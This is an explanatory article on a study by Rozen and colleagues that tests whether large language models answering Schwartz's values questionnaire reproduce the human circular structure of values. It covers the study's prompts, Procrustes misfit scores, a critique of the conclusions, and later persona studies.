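# Do Language Models Have Consistent Values? The Study by Rozen and Colleagues

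## How psychologists measure the structure of human values

Large language models generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six of them a questionnaire that psychologists use to find out what people consider important in life, to see how the answers fit together. People who value novelty highly tend to care less than others about keeping things as they are, and surveys have found this kind of pattern in many countries and age groups. When the models were given only the plain instructions, their answers mostly departed from it. The experiment's theory, questionnaire and standard of comparison all come from research on humans.

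### Values as goals on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed the theory, defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and "serve as guiding principles" in a person's life. Wanting security, unlike wanting lunch, counts as a value because it affects which job a person chooses, where they live and how they vote.

Earlier psychologists had listed values, including Milton Rokeach, whose list had 36. Schwartz added a rule for how values relate to one another. His 1992 theory had ten values, and *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) proposed a finer division into 19. In both versions the values form a circle, and neighbouring values shade into each other like colours on a colour wheel.

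Values are next to each other on the circle if one action can serve both, and opposite each other if they conflict in most decisions. Compatibility decreases with distance around the circle. For example, someone who leaves an office job to travel gains excitement (stimulation) and independence (self-direction) but gives up some security. If people make such trade-offs fairly consistently, those who prize stimulation should also tend to prize self-direction and care less about security.

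Researchers often divide the circle into four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs. Openness to change (independence and novelty) is opposite conservation (order, safety and custom). Self-enhancement (one's own success and power) is opposite self-transcendence (the welfare of others and of nature). Three values lie on the borders between groups. The last column of the table gives each value's typical importance in the human data described below.

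| Higher-order group | Value | What it aims at | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction–thought | Forming one's own ideas | 0.58 |
| | Self-direction–action | Choosing one's own actions | 0.60 |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | −0.11 |
| Border | Hedonism | Pleasure | 0.23 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | 0.08 |
| | Power–dominance | Control over people | −1.40 |
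| | Power–resources | Control over wealth and other resources | −1.33 |
| Border | Face | Protecting one's public image | 0.05 |
| Conservation | Security–personal | Safety in one's own surroundings | 0.28 |
| | Security–societal | A stable society | 0.32 |
| | Tradition | Keeping up customs | −0.72 |
| | Conformity–rules | Obeying rules and laws | −0.26 |
| | Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting others | −0.16 |
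| Border | Humility | Accepting one's own insignificance | −0.21 |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism–nature | Protecting the environment | −0.11 |
| | Universalism–concern | Justice and equality for all | 0.50 |
| | Universalism–tolerance | Accepting people who differ | 0.37 |
| | Benevolence–caring | The welfare of people close by | 0.79 |
| | Benevolence–dependability | Being someone others can rely on | 0.73 |

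### The questionnaire and its scoring

Psychologists measure the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 items, three for each value, and none uses the word "values". Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, quote an item for universalism–nature: "It is important to her to care for nature." Answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Only two of the six options express dissimilarity. Schwartz chose this imbalance because most people think it desirable to find values important, so their answers cluster near the upper end.

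A respondent's score for a value is the average of its three items. Some people answer 5 or 6 to nearly everything while others answer around 3, so researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's own average over all 57 items. A centred score of +1 for tradition means that the person rates tradition one scale point above their average answer. Schwartz argues for centring because trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others.

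Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that centred scores produced rounder circles than raw scores. They also argue that centring discards information about how much a person cares about values overall. Someone who gives every value a low rating may care less about having guiding principles, but after centring looks the same as someone who gives higher ratings but has the same relative preferences.

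### The human benchmark

Rozen and colleagues compared the models they tested with human data from Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), who pooled PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Researchers around the world had collected the answers between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions of the questionnaire.

One is a ranking, with benevolence, self-direction and concern for others near the top in most groups and tradition and power at the bottom. The table's last column shows the median of the 49 group averages, in centred scale points. Benevolence–caring, in first place, is about 2.2 points above power–dominance, in last, on a six-point scale. Most of the groups were convenience samples, meaning whoever the researchers could easily recruit, often students. Rozen and colleagues therefore checked the ranking against representative samples from the European Social Survey and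 found a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is decent support for the broad order, though the exact positions of some values could differ.

The other finding is that the values form a circle. When Schwartz and Cieciuch mapped the correlations between the 19 values, giving each group equal weight, all of them fell around the circle in the order that the theory predicts.

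The ranking of values does not imply their arrangement on the circle, or the reverse. Achievement and power are neighbours on the circle because people who care more about one tend to care more about the other, yet the typical group rates power about a point and a half below achievement. That correlation can't be inferred from the fact that most people care little for power.

### From answers to a map

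Take four invented respondents and just three values. Each cell gives the raw score, then the centred score.

| | Stimulation | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 → +1 | 6 → +2 | 1 → −3 |
| Ben | 4 → 0 | 5 → +1 | 3 → −1 |
| Chloe | 3 → 0 | 2 → −1 | 4 → +1 |
| Dan | 2 → −1 | 1 → −2 | 6 → +3 |

The first step is to correlate each pair of columns. For two values x and y the correlation is

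r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages across respondents and the sums run over respondents. It ranges from −1 to +1. Every centred column here happens to average zero, so the deviations are just the scores. For stimulation and self-direction the top line is (1 × 2) + (0 × 1) + (0 × −1) + (−1 × −2) = 4. The squares sum to 2 and 10, and r = 4/√20, or about 0.89. Stimulation and security come out at −0.95, self-direction and security at −0.99. As a group, these four people have no ranking at all, since all three values tie at zero, and yet the correlations are strong and follow the theory.

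Some of the negative correlation is a by-product of centring. Centred scores sum to zero for each person, so if one goes up, others must come down. With three otherwise unrelated values of equal spread, this alone would produce correlations of −0.5. With 19 values the figure is about −0.06, too small to change the circle's main pattern.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then turns the correlation table into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. If distance equals 1 minus the correlation, stimulation and self-direction are 0.11 apart, and security is nearly 2 units from both. A flat map can show these three distances exactly, but nineteen values make 171 pairs, and a flat map can rarely match that many distances at once. MDS therefore searches for the arrangement with the least total discrepancy, called stress. The human data form a rough ring, even though ordinary MDS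 doesn't force the points into one.

Two such maps are hard to compare directly because an MDS map has no natural "up" and no fixed size. Procrustes analysis deals with this by shifting, rotating and scaling one map until it lies as close as possible to the other. What remains is the misfit:

misfit = Σ (distance between the two positions of value i)², summed over the 19 values.

Rozen and colleagues used this number, which is zero when the maps coincide, to measure how far a model's value correlations are from the human ones.

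That comparison is made against the average human map, which is more specific than the theory. As Schwartz and Cieciuch point out, the theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them. The values are unevenly spaced on the human map, where those from the same higher-order group cluster together and societal security sits slightly inside the ring. Respondents whose values fell in perfect order at equal intervals would match the theory but still show some misfit with the map.

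Human groups do not match the average map perfectly either. Schwartz and Cieciuch rotated each group's map onto the pooled one and measured agreement with Tucker's phi, a similarity coefficient, counting anything above 0.90 as a match. On the first dimension, which separates personal from social concerns, all 49 groups matched. On the second, which roughly separates growth from self-protection, 40 matched, and Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85, a clear mismatch. Agreement on the second dimension was higher in more developed societies. Phi rises with similarity while Procrustes misfit falls, so these figures cannot be used directly as a human range for the models' scores.

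### Differences between people and structure within one person

If all four respondents were copies of Ana, the ranking would be clear, with self-direction first, stimulation second and security far behind. These priorities would also fit what the theory would lead us to expect of a single person. But nobody would differ from the average, so every deviation would be zero and the formula would give 0/0. The correlations would be undefined, so the map could not be drawn. Rozen and colleagues had this problem with one of their models, which gave some values the same score in every run.

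Near-copies can be worse, because they do produce correlations. If one of the four Anas rates stimulation 6 instead of 5, her centred stimulation score is slightly higher than the others' and her other two centred scores are slightly lower. This small change reverses the expected pattern. Self-direction and security, which are opposites in the theory, now correlate at +1, and the neighbours stimulation and self-direction correlate at −1.

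So the circle in the benchmark describes differences between people. As Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, people who consider a value more important than others in the sample do are likely to consider the conflicting value less important than others do. Schwartz's reasoning about trade-offs, however, concerns what happens within one person, and studying that requires different data.

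Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states*, distinguish value traits (a person's general priorities, as the PVQ-RR records them) from value states (how much a value matters in what the person is doing at the moment). Either can vary between people or within one person over time, which makes four structures. The benchmark circle is the between-person structure of traits. The within-person structure of states shows whether, at moments when stimulation matters more than usual to someone, self-direction does too. Skimina and colleagues argue that this structure is the most accurate way to examine the circle. Their three overlapping samples, of 449, 293 and 218 adults, filled in the questionnaire at three points several weeks apart and reported on their everyday actions for a week each time. All four structures were stable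 and fitted the circle to some degree, with deviations. Evidence for one structure is therefore some reason to expect the others, but does not establish them.

An earlier study suggests that the within-person pattern may arise from people settling trade-offs for themselves. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) collected reports on 13,873 acts by 374 people and found the circle only for acts that people had chosen freely. People's ranking of values in the moment also differed a good deal from their general ranking. Change over the years follows the circle as well. In *The structure of intraindividual value change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) found across four longitudinal studies that when one value grew more important to a person, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell.

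Researchers can also judge a single completed questionnaire. Daniel and colleagues did this for children and adolescents using unfolding analysis, a relative of MDS that maps people as well as values, placing each person nearest to the values he or she rates highest. They call a profile coherent if it gives neighbouring values similar importance and opposing values different importance. Across 13 samples totalling 7,126 participants, those with less coherent profiles at the start later changed their values more. This method can give Ana her own score regardless of how many copies of her there are.

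## The questionnaire experiment and its results

A value map requires many different respondents, but a language model is a single program. Rozen and colleagues therefore gave each model the questionnaire hundreds of times and treated each completed questionnaire, or run, as one respondent. They put all 57 items into one prompt and told the model to reply only with scores. They changed the description of who was answering between sets of runs to find out which descriptions made the runs resemble a human sample.

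### Models, runs and temperature

Two of the six models were commercial, GPT-4-0314 (an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The other four were open models, which anyone can download. They were the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 9B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 2, where B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers also tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and PaLM 2, but left out those results because they were similar.

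The study planned for each model to answer the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 3,000 runs per model and 18,000 in all.

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's answers. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and then picking one. At temperature T, the chance of picking option i is

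pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where pᵢ is the model's own probability for that option and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model gives the answer "5" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%. At temperature 1 it picks them in those proportions. At 0.7, one of the two settings in the experiment, the split becomes 64% to 36%. The other setting was 0, at which the model always picks the likelier answer. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0 should therefore give nearly identical runs, and almost all the variety has to come from changes to the prompt.

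### The five prompts

The basic prompt asks how much each person described "is like you" and gives no hint of who "you" might be. The other four prompts add an instruction that begins "Answer as".

The value anchor adds the instruction "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one value. The phrase for conformity–rules is "obeying all rules and laws", and the one for universalism–nature is "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Rozen and colleagues took these phrases from a different value scale, the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, so that the anchor would name the same value as the questionnaire without repeating its items. *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) introduced that scale as a forced-choice method. The wording is still close to the questionnaire's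 in places. One questionnaire item describes a person who wants "never to annoy anyone", and the matching anchor is "making sure you never upset or annoy others".

In the published list of anchors, the phrases for the two power values seem to be swapped, with money listed under power–dominance and authority over others under power–resources. This should matter little, because the two values are neighbours on the circle and the value correlations don't depend on the anchors' labels. The list also contains a twentieth phrase, about animal welfare, which the questionnaire does not measure. The researchers do not report how many of the 300 runs used each phrase.

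The three remaining prompts describe a person without naming a value:

- The demographic prompt gives an age between 18 and 75, a gender, a line of work and a hobby, all drawn at random. The lines of work are broad ("clerical work", "farm work"), and the hobbies range from bingo to hiking.
- For the generated persona prompt, the model first writes a character sketch of two or three sentences and then answers as that character. One of Gemini's was Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who is passionate about her career.
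- The names prompt gives only a title and a surname, such as Ms. Garcia or Mr. Kim. There were 300 combinations, 60 from each of five ethnic groups.

### Value rankings

The models mostly ranked the values in a human-like order. For many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation with the human ranking was above 0.8. With value anchors, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. At temperature 0, all six models given value anchors ranked tradition 17th and the two power values below it, as people do.

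The models differed from people higher in the ranking. Universalism–tolerance, which is sixth in the human data, came first in four of the six models. Hedonism is ninth for people, but five of the models placed it between 13th and 16th. If each value served as the anchor about equally often, each would have received a similar boost, so the anchors are unlikely to explain these differences.

The clearest exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt. It ranked conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring 18th, while people rank them 16th and first, respectively. In the first preprint, Rozen and colleagues reported rank correlations of 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.29 at temperature 0.7. They later suggested that answers like these reflect "training data artifacts", though they did not test this. Another possibility is that a model trained to be a rule-following assistant rates rule-followers as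 similar to itself.

Gemini also departed from the human order when it answered under different names at temperature 0.7. Benevolence–caring dropped to 13th and humility rose to second. The published ranks for this condition correlate with the human order at only about 0.49.

### Value correlations

A model could rank values much as humans do without producing a human-like map. When Gemini answered under different names at temperature 0, its published ranks correlated with the human ranks at about 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.79 for its anchored ranks. But its map matched the human one far less closely, with a Procrustes misfit of 0.71, compared with 0.11 for the anchored runs.

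The table gives the misfit for every model and prompt. The first figure in each cell is for temperature 0 and the second is for 0.7. Lower figures mean a closer match to the human map.

| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Generated persona | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
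| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

Two cells for Gemma 2 27B have no figure at temperature 0. With the basic prompt, the model gave some values the same score in every run, and its replies to the demographic prompt were not in a usable form.

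The basic prompt scored between 0.42 and 0.92, and the value anchor between 0.10 and 0.23. Rozen and colleagues also report that the anchored maps correlated with the human map at 0.87 to 0.95. This looks like the same result in another form. If the misfit is scaled to run from 0 to 1, as it seems to be here, then

r = √(1 − misfit),

and misfits of 0.10 and 0.23 become correlations of about 0.95 and 0.88. On the same conversion, GPT-4's basic-prompt misfit of 0.92 is a correlation of about 0.28.

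The anchor had the lowest misfit in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature. Both exceptions are at temperature 0.7, where demographic details did slightly better than the anchor for Gemma 2 27B (0.15 against 0.17) and generated personas equalled it for GPT-4 (0.22 each). Names came close for Gemma 2 9B, at 0.12 against 0.11. The researchers give no margin of error for the misfits, so gaps this small may be due to chance. The anchor's advantage is much larger for the Llama models and Gemini, and is hard to doubt there.

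The anchor prompt's results also varied least with temperature. Its misfit changed by at most 0.02 in any model, whereas Gemini's misfit with demographic details rose from 0.42 to 0.75 and Gemma 2 9B's misfit with the basic prompt nearly doubled.

As a further check, the researchers had the Llama models answer each item before seeing the next. They skipped the commercial models because this method costs more. The anchor again had the lowest misfit of the four prompts, at 0.18 for the 8B model and 0.14 for the 70B. The rankings did not differ significantly between the two methods. For three of the four prompts, in both models, the published misfits are identical at the two temperatures. Answers sampled at 0.7 would rarely match so exactly, so a copying error is possible.

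### Scores fall with distance from the anchor

Rozen and colleagues examined the scores from the anchored runs to find out how one named value could affect the whole map. They arranged the 19 values in their order around the circle, shifted each set of scores so that the anchored value came first, and averaged the scores across all the anchors.

The anchored value had the highest average score, as expected, and its neighbours scored nearly as high. Scores then fell with distance around the circle, reached their lowest point near the opposite side and rose again, roughly following a sine wave. With "obeying all rules and laws" as the anchor, this pattern would mean high scores for tradition and interpersonal conformity and low ones for stimulation and self-direction, although the instruction mentions none of these four values.

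According to the researchers, anchoring brings the value correlations closer to the human ones because of this wave. Gemma 2 9B does not fit this explanation neatly, since its anchored misfits, 0.10 and 0.11, were among the lowest in the study even though it was the only model whose scores did not follow the wave. The researchers mention this exception but do not explain it.

### How Rozen and colleagues interpret the results

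The main conclusion of Rozen and colleagues is that a language model can answer a questionnaire like a population of people if it is given a suitable prompt, but not if it is given the questionnaire alone. They write that with value anchors, a model can produce a varied "population" in which each member has distinct but coherent priorities.

Because the anchor includes no instructions for rating the other 18 values, Rozen and colleagues take the human-like pattern as a sign that the models have learned "a deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures".

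Rozen and colleagues leave open where such an understanding would come from. Models might acquire it in pre-training, when they learn to predict large amounts of text. But earlier studies that looked for values in newspapers and social media did not necessarily find the relations that the theory predicts. Rozen and colleagues suggest that this may be because a text can present both sides of a dilemma, whereas people tend to settle such conflicts over time. Those studies also relied mostly on word counts and similar methods, so they may have missed relations that a language model, which takes context into account, could detect. The pattern could instead come from later training, including training on human ratings of a model's answers. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose examining the training data and testing copies of a model saved at different stages, neither of which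 they did in this study.

Rozen and colleagues suggest that psychologists could generate large simulated samples to try out hypotheses or improve a questionnaire before giving it to people. They also suggest that developers could measure how human-like a model's text is, especially in dialogue, by checking how closely the correlations between its values match those found in humans.

Rozen and colleagues note that their study was limited to five prompts, two temperatures, six models and one questionnaire with fixed answers. They suggest trying other measures and more open-ended writing. They also warn that biases in the training data could affect how models express the values of different demographic groups. Value rankings may vary between populations, but they expect the circular structure to be more stable.

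### Changes since the first preprint

The July 2024 preprint covered only GPT-4 and Gemini. Rozen and colleagues added the four open models, the misfits for the basic prompt and the analysis of the wave before presenting the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in Singapore in April 2025.

Rozen and colleagues had also removed Cronbach's alpha, which the preprint reported. This statistic is high when the three items for a value rise and fall together across runs, and researchers often want it to be at least 0.60. With the basic prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4's alpha was 0.14. Gemini gave the same answer in every run to 50 of the 57 items. Rozen and colleagues concluded that language models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with coherent priorities.

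Alpha is weak evidence for that, because it depends on differences between runs. Suppose a model rates all three tradition items 5 in every run, apart from an occasional random 4. The three answers agree almost perfectly, but alpha is close to zero because the only differences between runs are random. The conference version has no alphas and omits the sentence about individuals, but it still describes answers to items for the same value as inconsistent under the basic prompt.

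### The age of the models

All these scores are for models from 2023 and 2024. In *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, the automation company Make told customers that they could no longer select GPT-4-0314 from that date and that it would send their requests to GPT-4.1 instead. Researchers can still download the open models and repeat that part of the experiment.

GPT-4-0314 ranked obeying rules first, but later OpenAI models have answered the same questionnaire quite differently. *All Accept No Reject*, a study of language models as reviewers of academic papers, found that six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, all gave low weight to conservation values, the group that includes conformity. The anchoring result has held up better so far. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) used similar prompts on seven other models with a shorter questionnaire, and found similarity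 scores of around 0.8, or a misfit of about 0.2.

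## What the experiment can and cannot show about coherence

Rozen and colleagues draw two conclusions from the basic prompt. The first is that a model given only the questionnaire does not answer like a varied group of people, and the misfits support this. The second, stronger conclusion is that the answers probably come from quirks of the training data "rather than coherent value systems". The missing circle is poor evidence for the second conclusion, because a model with perfectly coherent values could also fail to produce the circle.

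### Why a steady respondent produces no circle

If a model has settled priorities, only its small departures from its usual scores affect the correlations, as with the near-copies of Ana. A model that put benevolence first and power last in every run would get the same map as one that put power first and benevolence last, provided their departures were alike. If the departures are random, any pattern in the map is due to chance.

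With the basic prompt at temperature 0, there was very little to make the runs differ. According to the first preprint, half the runs used the male version of the questionnaire ("important to him") and half the female version, and this seems to have been the only planned difference. If a model always answered each version in the same way, the 300 runs would produce only two distinct sets of answers. Any two values whose scores changed between versions would then correlate at exactly +1 or −1, and the map would show two clumps. Gemini came close to this, giving the same answer every time to 50 of the 57 items. GPT-4 varied more, and Rozen and colleagues found only one item that it answered the same way in every run.

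At temperature 0.7, chance varies a model's answers somewhat, and this variation could in principle produce a circle of values, because each of the 57 answers depends on those before it. A model that happened to rate an early tradition item highly might keep answering as a traditional person would and rate conformity highly too. The results may reflect this, since the basic prompt's misfit was lower at 0.7 than at 0 in four of the five models with both figures. But a model with settled priorities would return to its usual answers after one odd one.

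Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that the basic prompt produced "minimal variance". That is a failure if the goal is to simulate a population, but in a single person, giving the same answers every time would normally be a sign of settled values.

### Conflicting answers about the same value

Better evidence of incoherence would come from items that measure the same value. A model that rates one tradition item 6 and another 2 is inconsistent about tradition, even if it repeats those ratings on every run. Rozen and colleagues say that the models answered such items inconsistently under the basic prompt, which is a more serious problem than the missing circle.

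The only figures they have published for it are the preprint's values of Cronbach's alpha, which have the same weakness as the map because they too depend on differences between runs. At temperature 0.7, Rozen and colleagues reported average alphas of 0.00 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Gemini. Random errors around any fixed profile would give such values, whether or not the profile made sense. Psychologists face a milder form of this problem when the people in a sample are too alike. *The Relationship between Differentiation of Self and Psychological Adjustment to Separation* raises this as a possible explanation for its own low alphas.

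A more direct test would measure the gaps between the three answers within each run and compare them with the gaps in human questionnaires. People don't answer all three items identically either. The power–dominance items in the paper's appendix describe someone who wants admiration, someone who likes taking charge and someone who seeks positions of power. A person could accept the first two and reject the third without being confused. Rozen and colleagues do not report the gaps, so it is hard to tell how inconsistent the models were by human standards.

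Other researchers have measured consistency without needing a varied set of respondents. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) defines it as the similarity of a model's answers when a question is reworded, translated, asked in open-ended form or replaced by a related one. A model could be consistent in this sense even if its answers did not produce the circle. The study tested models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics, and found them relatively consistent across rewordings and between multiple-choice and open-ended forms.

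A model could also pass the test while rating both tradition and stimulation very highly, which would be incoherent under Schwartz's theory. To detect this, researchers need to examine the profile itself, as Daniel and colleagues did for individual children and adolescents. Rozen and colleagues do not report such an analysis for the basic prompt, so we don't know whether each model's usual answers form a coherent profile.

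### Why anchoring produces a circle

With value anchors the runs do differ, and in a very regular way. The wave in the anchored scores is enough to produce a circle by itself. Give every value an angle on the circle, and suppose that when the anchor is at angle φ, a value at angle θ scores

a + b·cos(θ − φ).

Here a is the value's average score and b is the height of the wave. If the anchors are evenly spread around the circle, the cosine averages zero, so each of the value's scores differs from its average by b·cos(θ − φ).

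To find the correlation between values at θ₁ and θ₂, multiply their deviations and average over the anchors. A product of two cosines can be split into two parts:

cos(θ₁ − φ)·cos(θ₂ − φ) = ½cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + ½cos(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2φ).

The second part averages zero, leaving a covariance of (b²/2)·cos(θ₁ − θ₂). By the same rule each value has a variance of b²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

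The correlation between two values is therefore the cosine of the angle between them and does not depend on a or b. This is true even if each value has its own a, so the circle would appear however the values were ranked.

Real answers also contain noise. If each score has independent noise with variance σ², the covariance stays the same but the variance rises to b²/2 + σ², and the correlation becomes

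r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂) / (1 + 2σ²/b²).

The table shows the results of both formulas for 19 equally spaced values, about 19 degrees apart. The last column is calculated for a wave one scale point high with added noise. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which halves every correlation.

| Steps apart on the circle | Angle | Correlation without noise | Correlation with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
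| 1 (neighbours) | 19° | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 57° | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 95° | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 7 | 133° | −0.68 | −0.34 |
| 9 (most distant) | 171° | −0.99 | −0.49 |

Noise weakens the correlations but leaves them in the same order, so the values keep their places around the circle. This may be why the anchored misfits hardly changed with temperature.

The formula also suggests why other persona prompts did worse. Names and hobbies may change a model's priorities only slightly, which makes b small compared with the noise. Rozen and colleagues published GPT-4's average scores when it answered under different names. At temperature 0, six values have the same centred average, 0.66. They are the two self-direction values, the two benevolence values, and universalism's concern and tolerance. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 gave nearly all 18 items the same high rating whatever the name.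 A map can't show how these six values trade off against one another if their ratings don't change. A poor fit with names may therefore mean that the names produced too little variety, even if the model has learned how the values are related.

### Knowing how values fit together and holding them

As the derivation might suggest, the researchers built in part of the anchoring result. People answering a survey bring their own differences, but here the researchers chose 19 starting points covering the whole circle and told the model to adopt each in turn.

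Rozen and colleagues reply that even the anchor prompt mentioned only one value and gave no instructions about the rest. A simple calculation supports this reply. If a model followed the anchor literally, raising the score of the named value and leaving the other 18 unchanged, every pair of values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, across the 19 anchors. Neighbours would be no closer than opposites, and there would be no circle. To produce the wave, a model has to change the scores of the unnamed values too, each in the right direction. The information about which values go together therefore came from the models, even though the experimenters created the variety of respondents.

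The scores don't show how deep that knowledge goes. Values that are neighbours on the circle often have similar descriptions, so a model could partly reproduce the pattern by matching an anchor phrase to items that resemble it. This would explain high scores for neighbours better than low scores for opposites. Schwartz also published the circle in 1992, and the models' training text may well include accounts of it. A model that had learned the theory from textbooks could produce the same scores as one in which the human-like pattern emerged "organically", as Rozen and colleagues say it did.

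Knowing how values fit together, even deeply, is different from holding any of them. A novelist who can write a convincing monk and a convincing gambler could fill in the questionnaire as either. If the novelist did this for 19 characters spread around the circle, the answers would produce a good value map. The map would show that the novelist understands people, but not which values the novelist holds. In the anchored runs, the model likewise answers as the person each prompt describes.

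The circle is more informative in humans because people's priorities differ for their own reasons, not because someone assigned them, and the same trade-offs appear in their behavior. The anchored circle shows that a model can turn one stated priority into a plausible set of others, which is the ability that is useful for building simulated personas. It does not show which priorities the model would follow if no one told it whom to imitate.

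The wave is better evidence of a coherent persona than the map because it describes how the scores within a run relate to each other. But Rozen and colleagues averaged it over all the anchors, so a few badly played personas could go unnoticed among many good ones.

### How to read the misfit

The correlations reported for the anchored maps are probably the misfits restated by the formula r = √(1 − misfit), which follows from how Procrustes analysis works. In *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations* (Borg and Mair, 2022), the psychologist Ingwer Borg and the statistician Patrick Mair prove that a map shrinks when Procrustes analysis fits it to a target, and that its size relative to the target equals r, the correlation between the two sets of coordinates. If the target has size 1, the misfit is

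1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²,

which rearranges to the formula. R Documentation's *procrustes {vegan}*, a manual page for statistical software, also gives it. Rozen and colleagues do not say how they calculated their correlations, but if they used this formula, the correlations shouldn't count as separate support.

On this conversion, the basic prompt's correlations run from about 0.28 to 0.76. The lower figure does not necessarily show any resemblance to the human map, because Procrustes analysis rotates and scales the maps to make them match, so even two random maps will appear somewhat alike. Borg and Mair found that random maps had an average correlation of 0.366 with 13 points and 0.190 with 50. These averages are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points. For 19 points, that implies an average correlation of about 0.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.1,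 which corresponds to a typical misfit of around 0.9.

By this standard, GPT-4's maps under the basic prompt (0.92 and 0.88) look like what chance would produce, and so does Gemini's at temperature 0 (0.87). Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 (0.80) and Gemma 2 9B at temperature 0.7 (0.82) are within the range that random maps would often reach. The other six basic-prompt misfits, from 0.42 to 0.69, are too low to be likely by chance. In those cases the basic prompt produced some human-like structure, though much less than the anchor did.

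Langeheine (1982), who ran similar simulations in *Statistical Evaluation of Measures of Fit in the Lingoes-Borg Procrustean Individual Differences*, warned that fitting better than a random map is not much of an achievement. A more demanding comparison is a map that gets one of the two dimensions right and flattens the other completely, which would have a misfit of 0.5 for an evenly spaced ring. A basic-prompt score of 0.44 or 0.61 could therefore come from a model whose runs differ along one broad contrast, such as personal against social concerns, and reproduce little of the rest of the circle. The anchored maps, with misfits of 0.23 or less, must capture much of both dimensions.

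The study lacks a human score for comparison. Rozen and colleagues could have drawn 300 people at random from the public data, mapped their answers and measured the misfit with the full human map. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a misfit of 0.10 is as close as a sample of real people would come.

Such a sample would also show whether the anchored personas are exaggerated. Because Procrustes analysis rescales the maps, the misfit depends little on how strong the correlations are. Personas that strongly favor one value and strongly reject its opposite could match the human map as closely as people with ordinary, mixed priorities do.

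## Later studies and what they mean for measuring a model's values

A persona can fit the human map of values and still make choices that nobody with those values would make. Researchers who use simulated personas therefore need to know whether the personas' choices match their values. To study the model itself, they also need to know how it answers when no one assigns it a value.

### Values and behaviour in simulated people

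Yehudai and colleagues, including Rozen, asked seven open models more than five million questions. They used Schwartz's older list of ten values, a 40-item version of the questionnaire and one prompt for each value. Each prompt named the value and then described it, so the prompt for power also mentioned prestige and control over people and resources.

Their structure score is 1 minus the Procrustes misfit, so higher is better. With equal numbers of respondents from each prompt, the score ranged from 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.84 for Llama 3 70B. Going by Borg and Mair's simulations, random maps of ten points would score about 0.2.

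Real populations don't divide into ten equal groups with one dominant value each. In the human research that Yehudai and colleagues drew on, up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. The researchers tried several ways to account for this. The table gives the average score across the seven models.

| Simulated population | Structure score |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for the ten prompts | 0.79 |
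| Human shares, counting only people with a dominant value | 0.81 |
| Human shares, with everyone else spread evenly over the ten prompts | 0.82 |
| Human shares, with the unprompted model standing in for everyone else | 0.83 |
| Larger shares for prompts that produced more human-like answers | 0.79 |

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that using the unprompted model is the most effective way to simulate people without a dominant value. This worked best in six of the seven models. But they don't report a structure score for the unprompted model alone, so they did not repeat the test that most models failed under the basic prompt.

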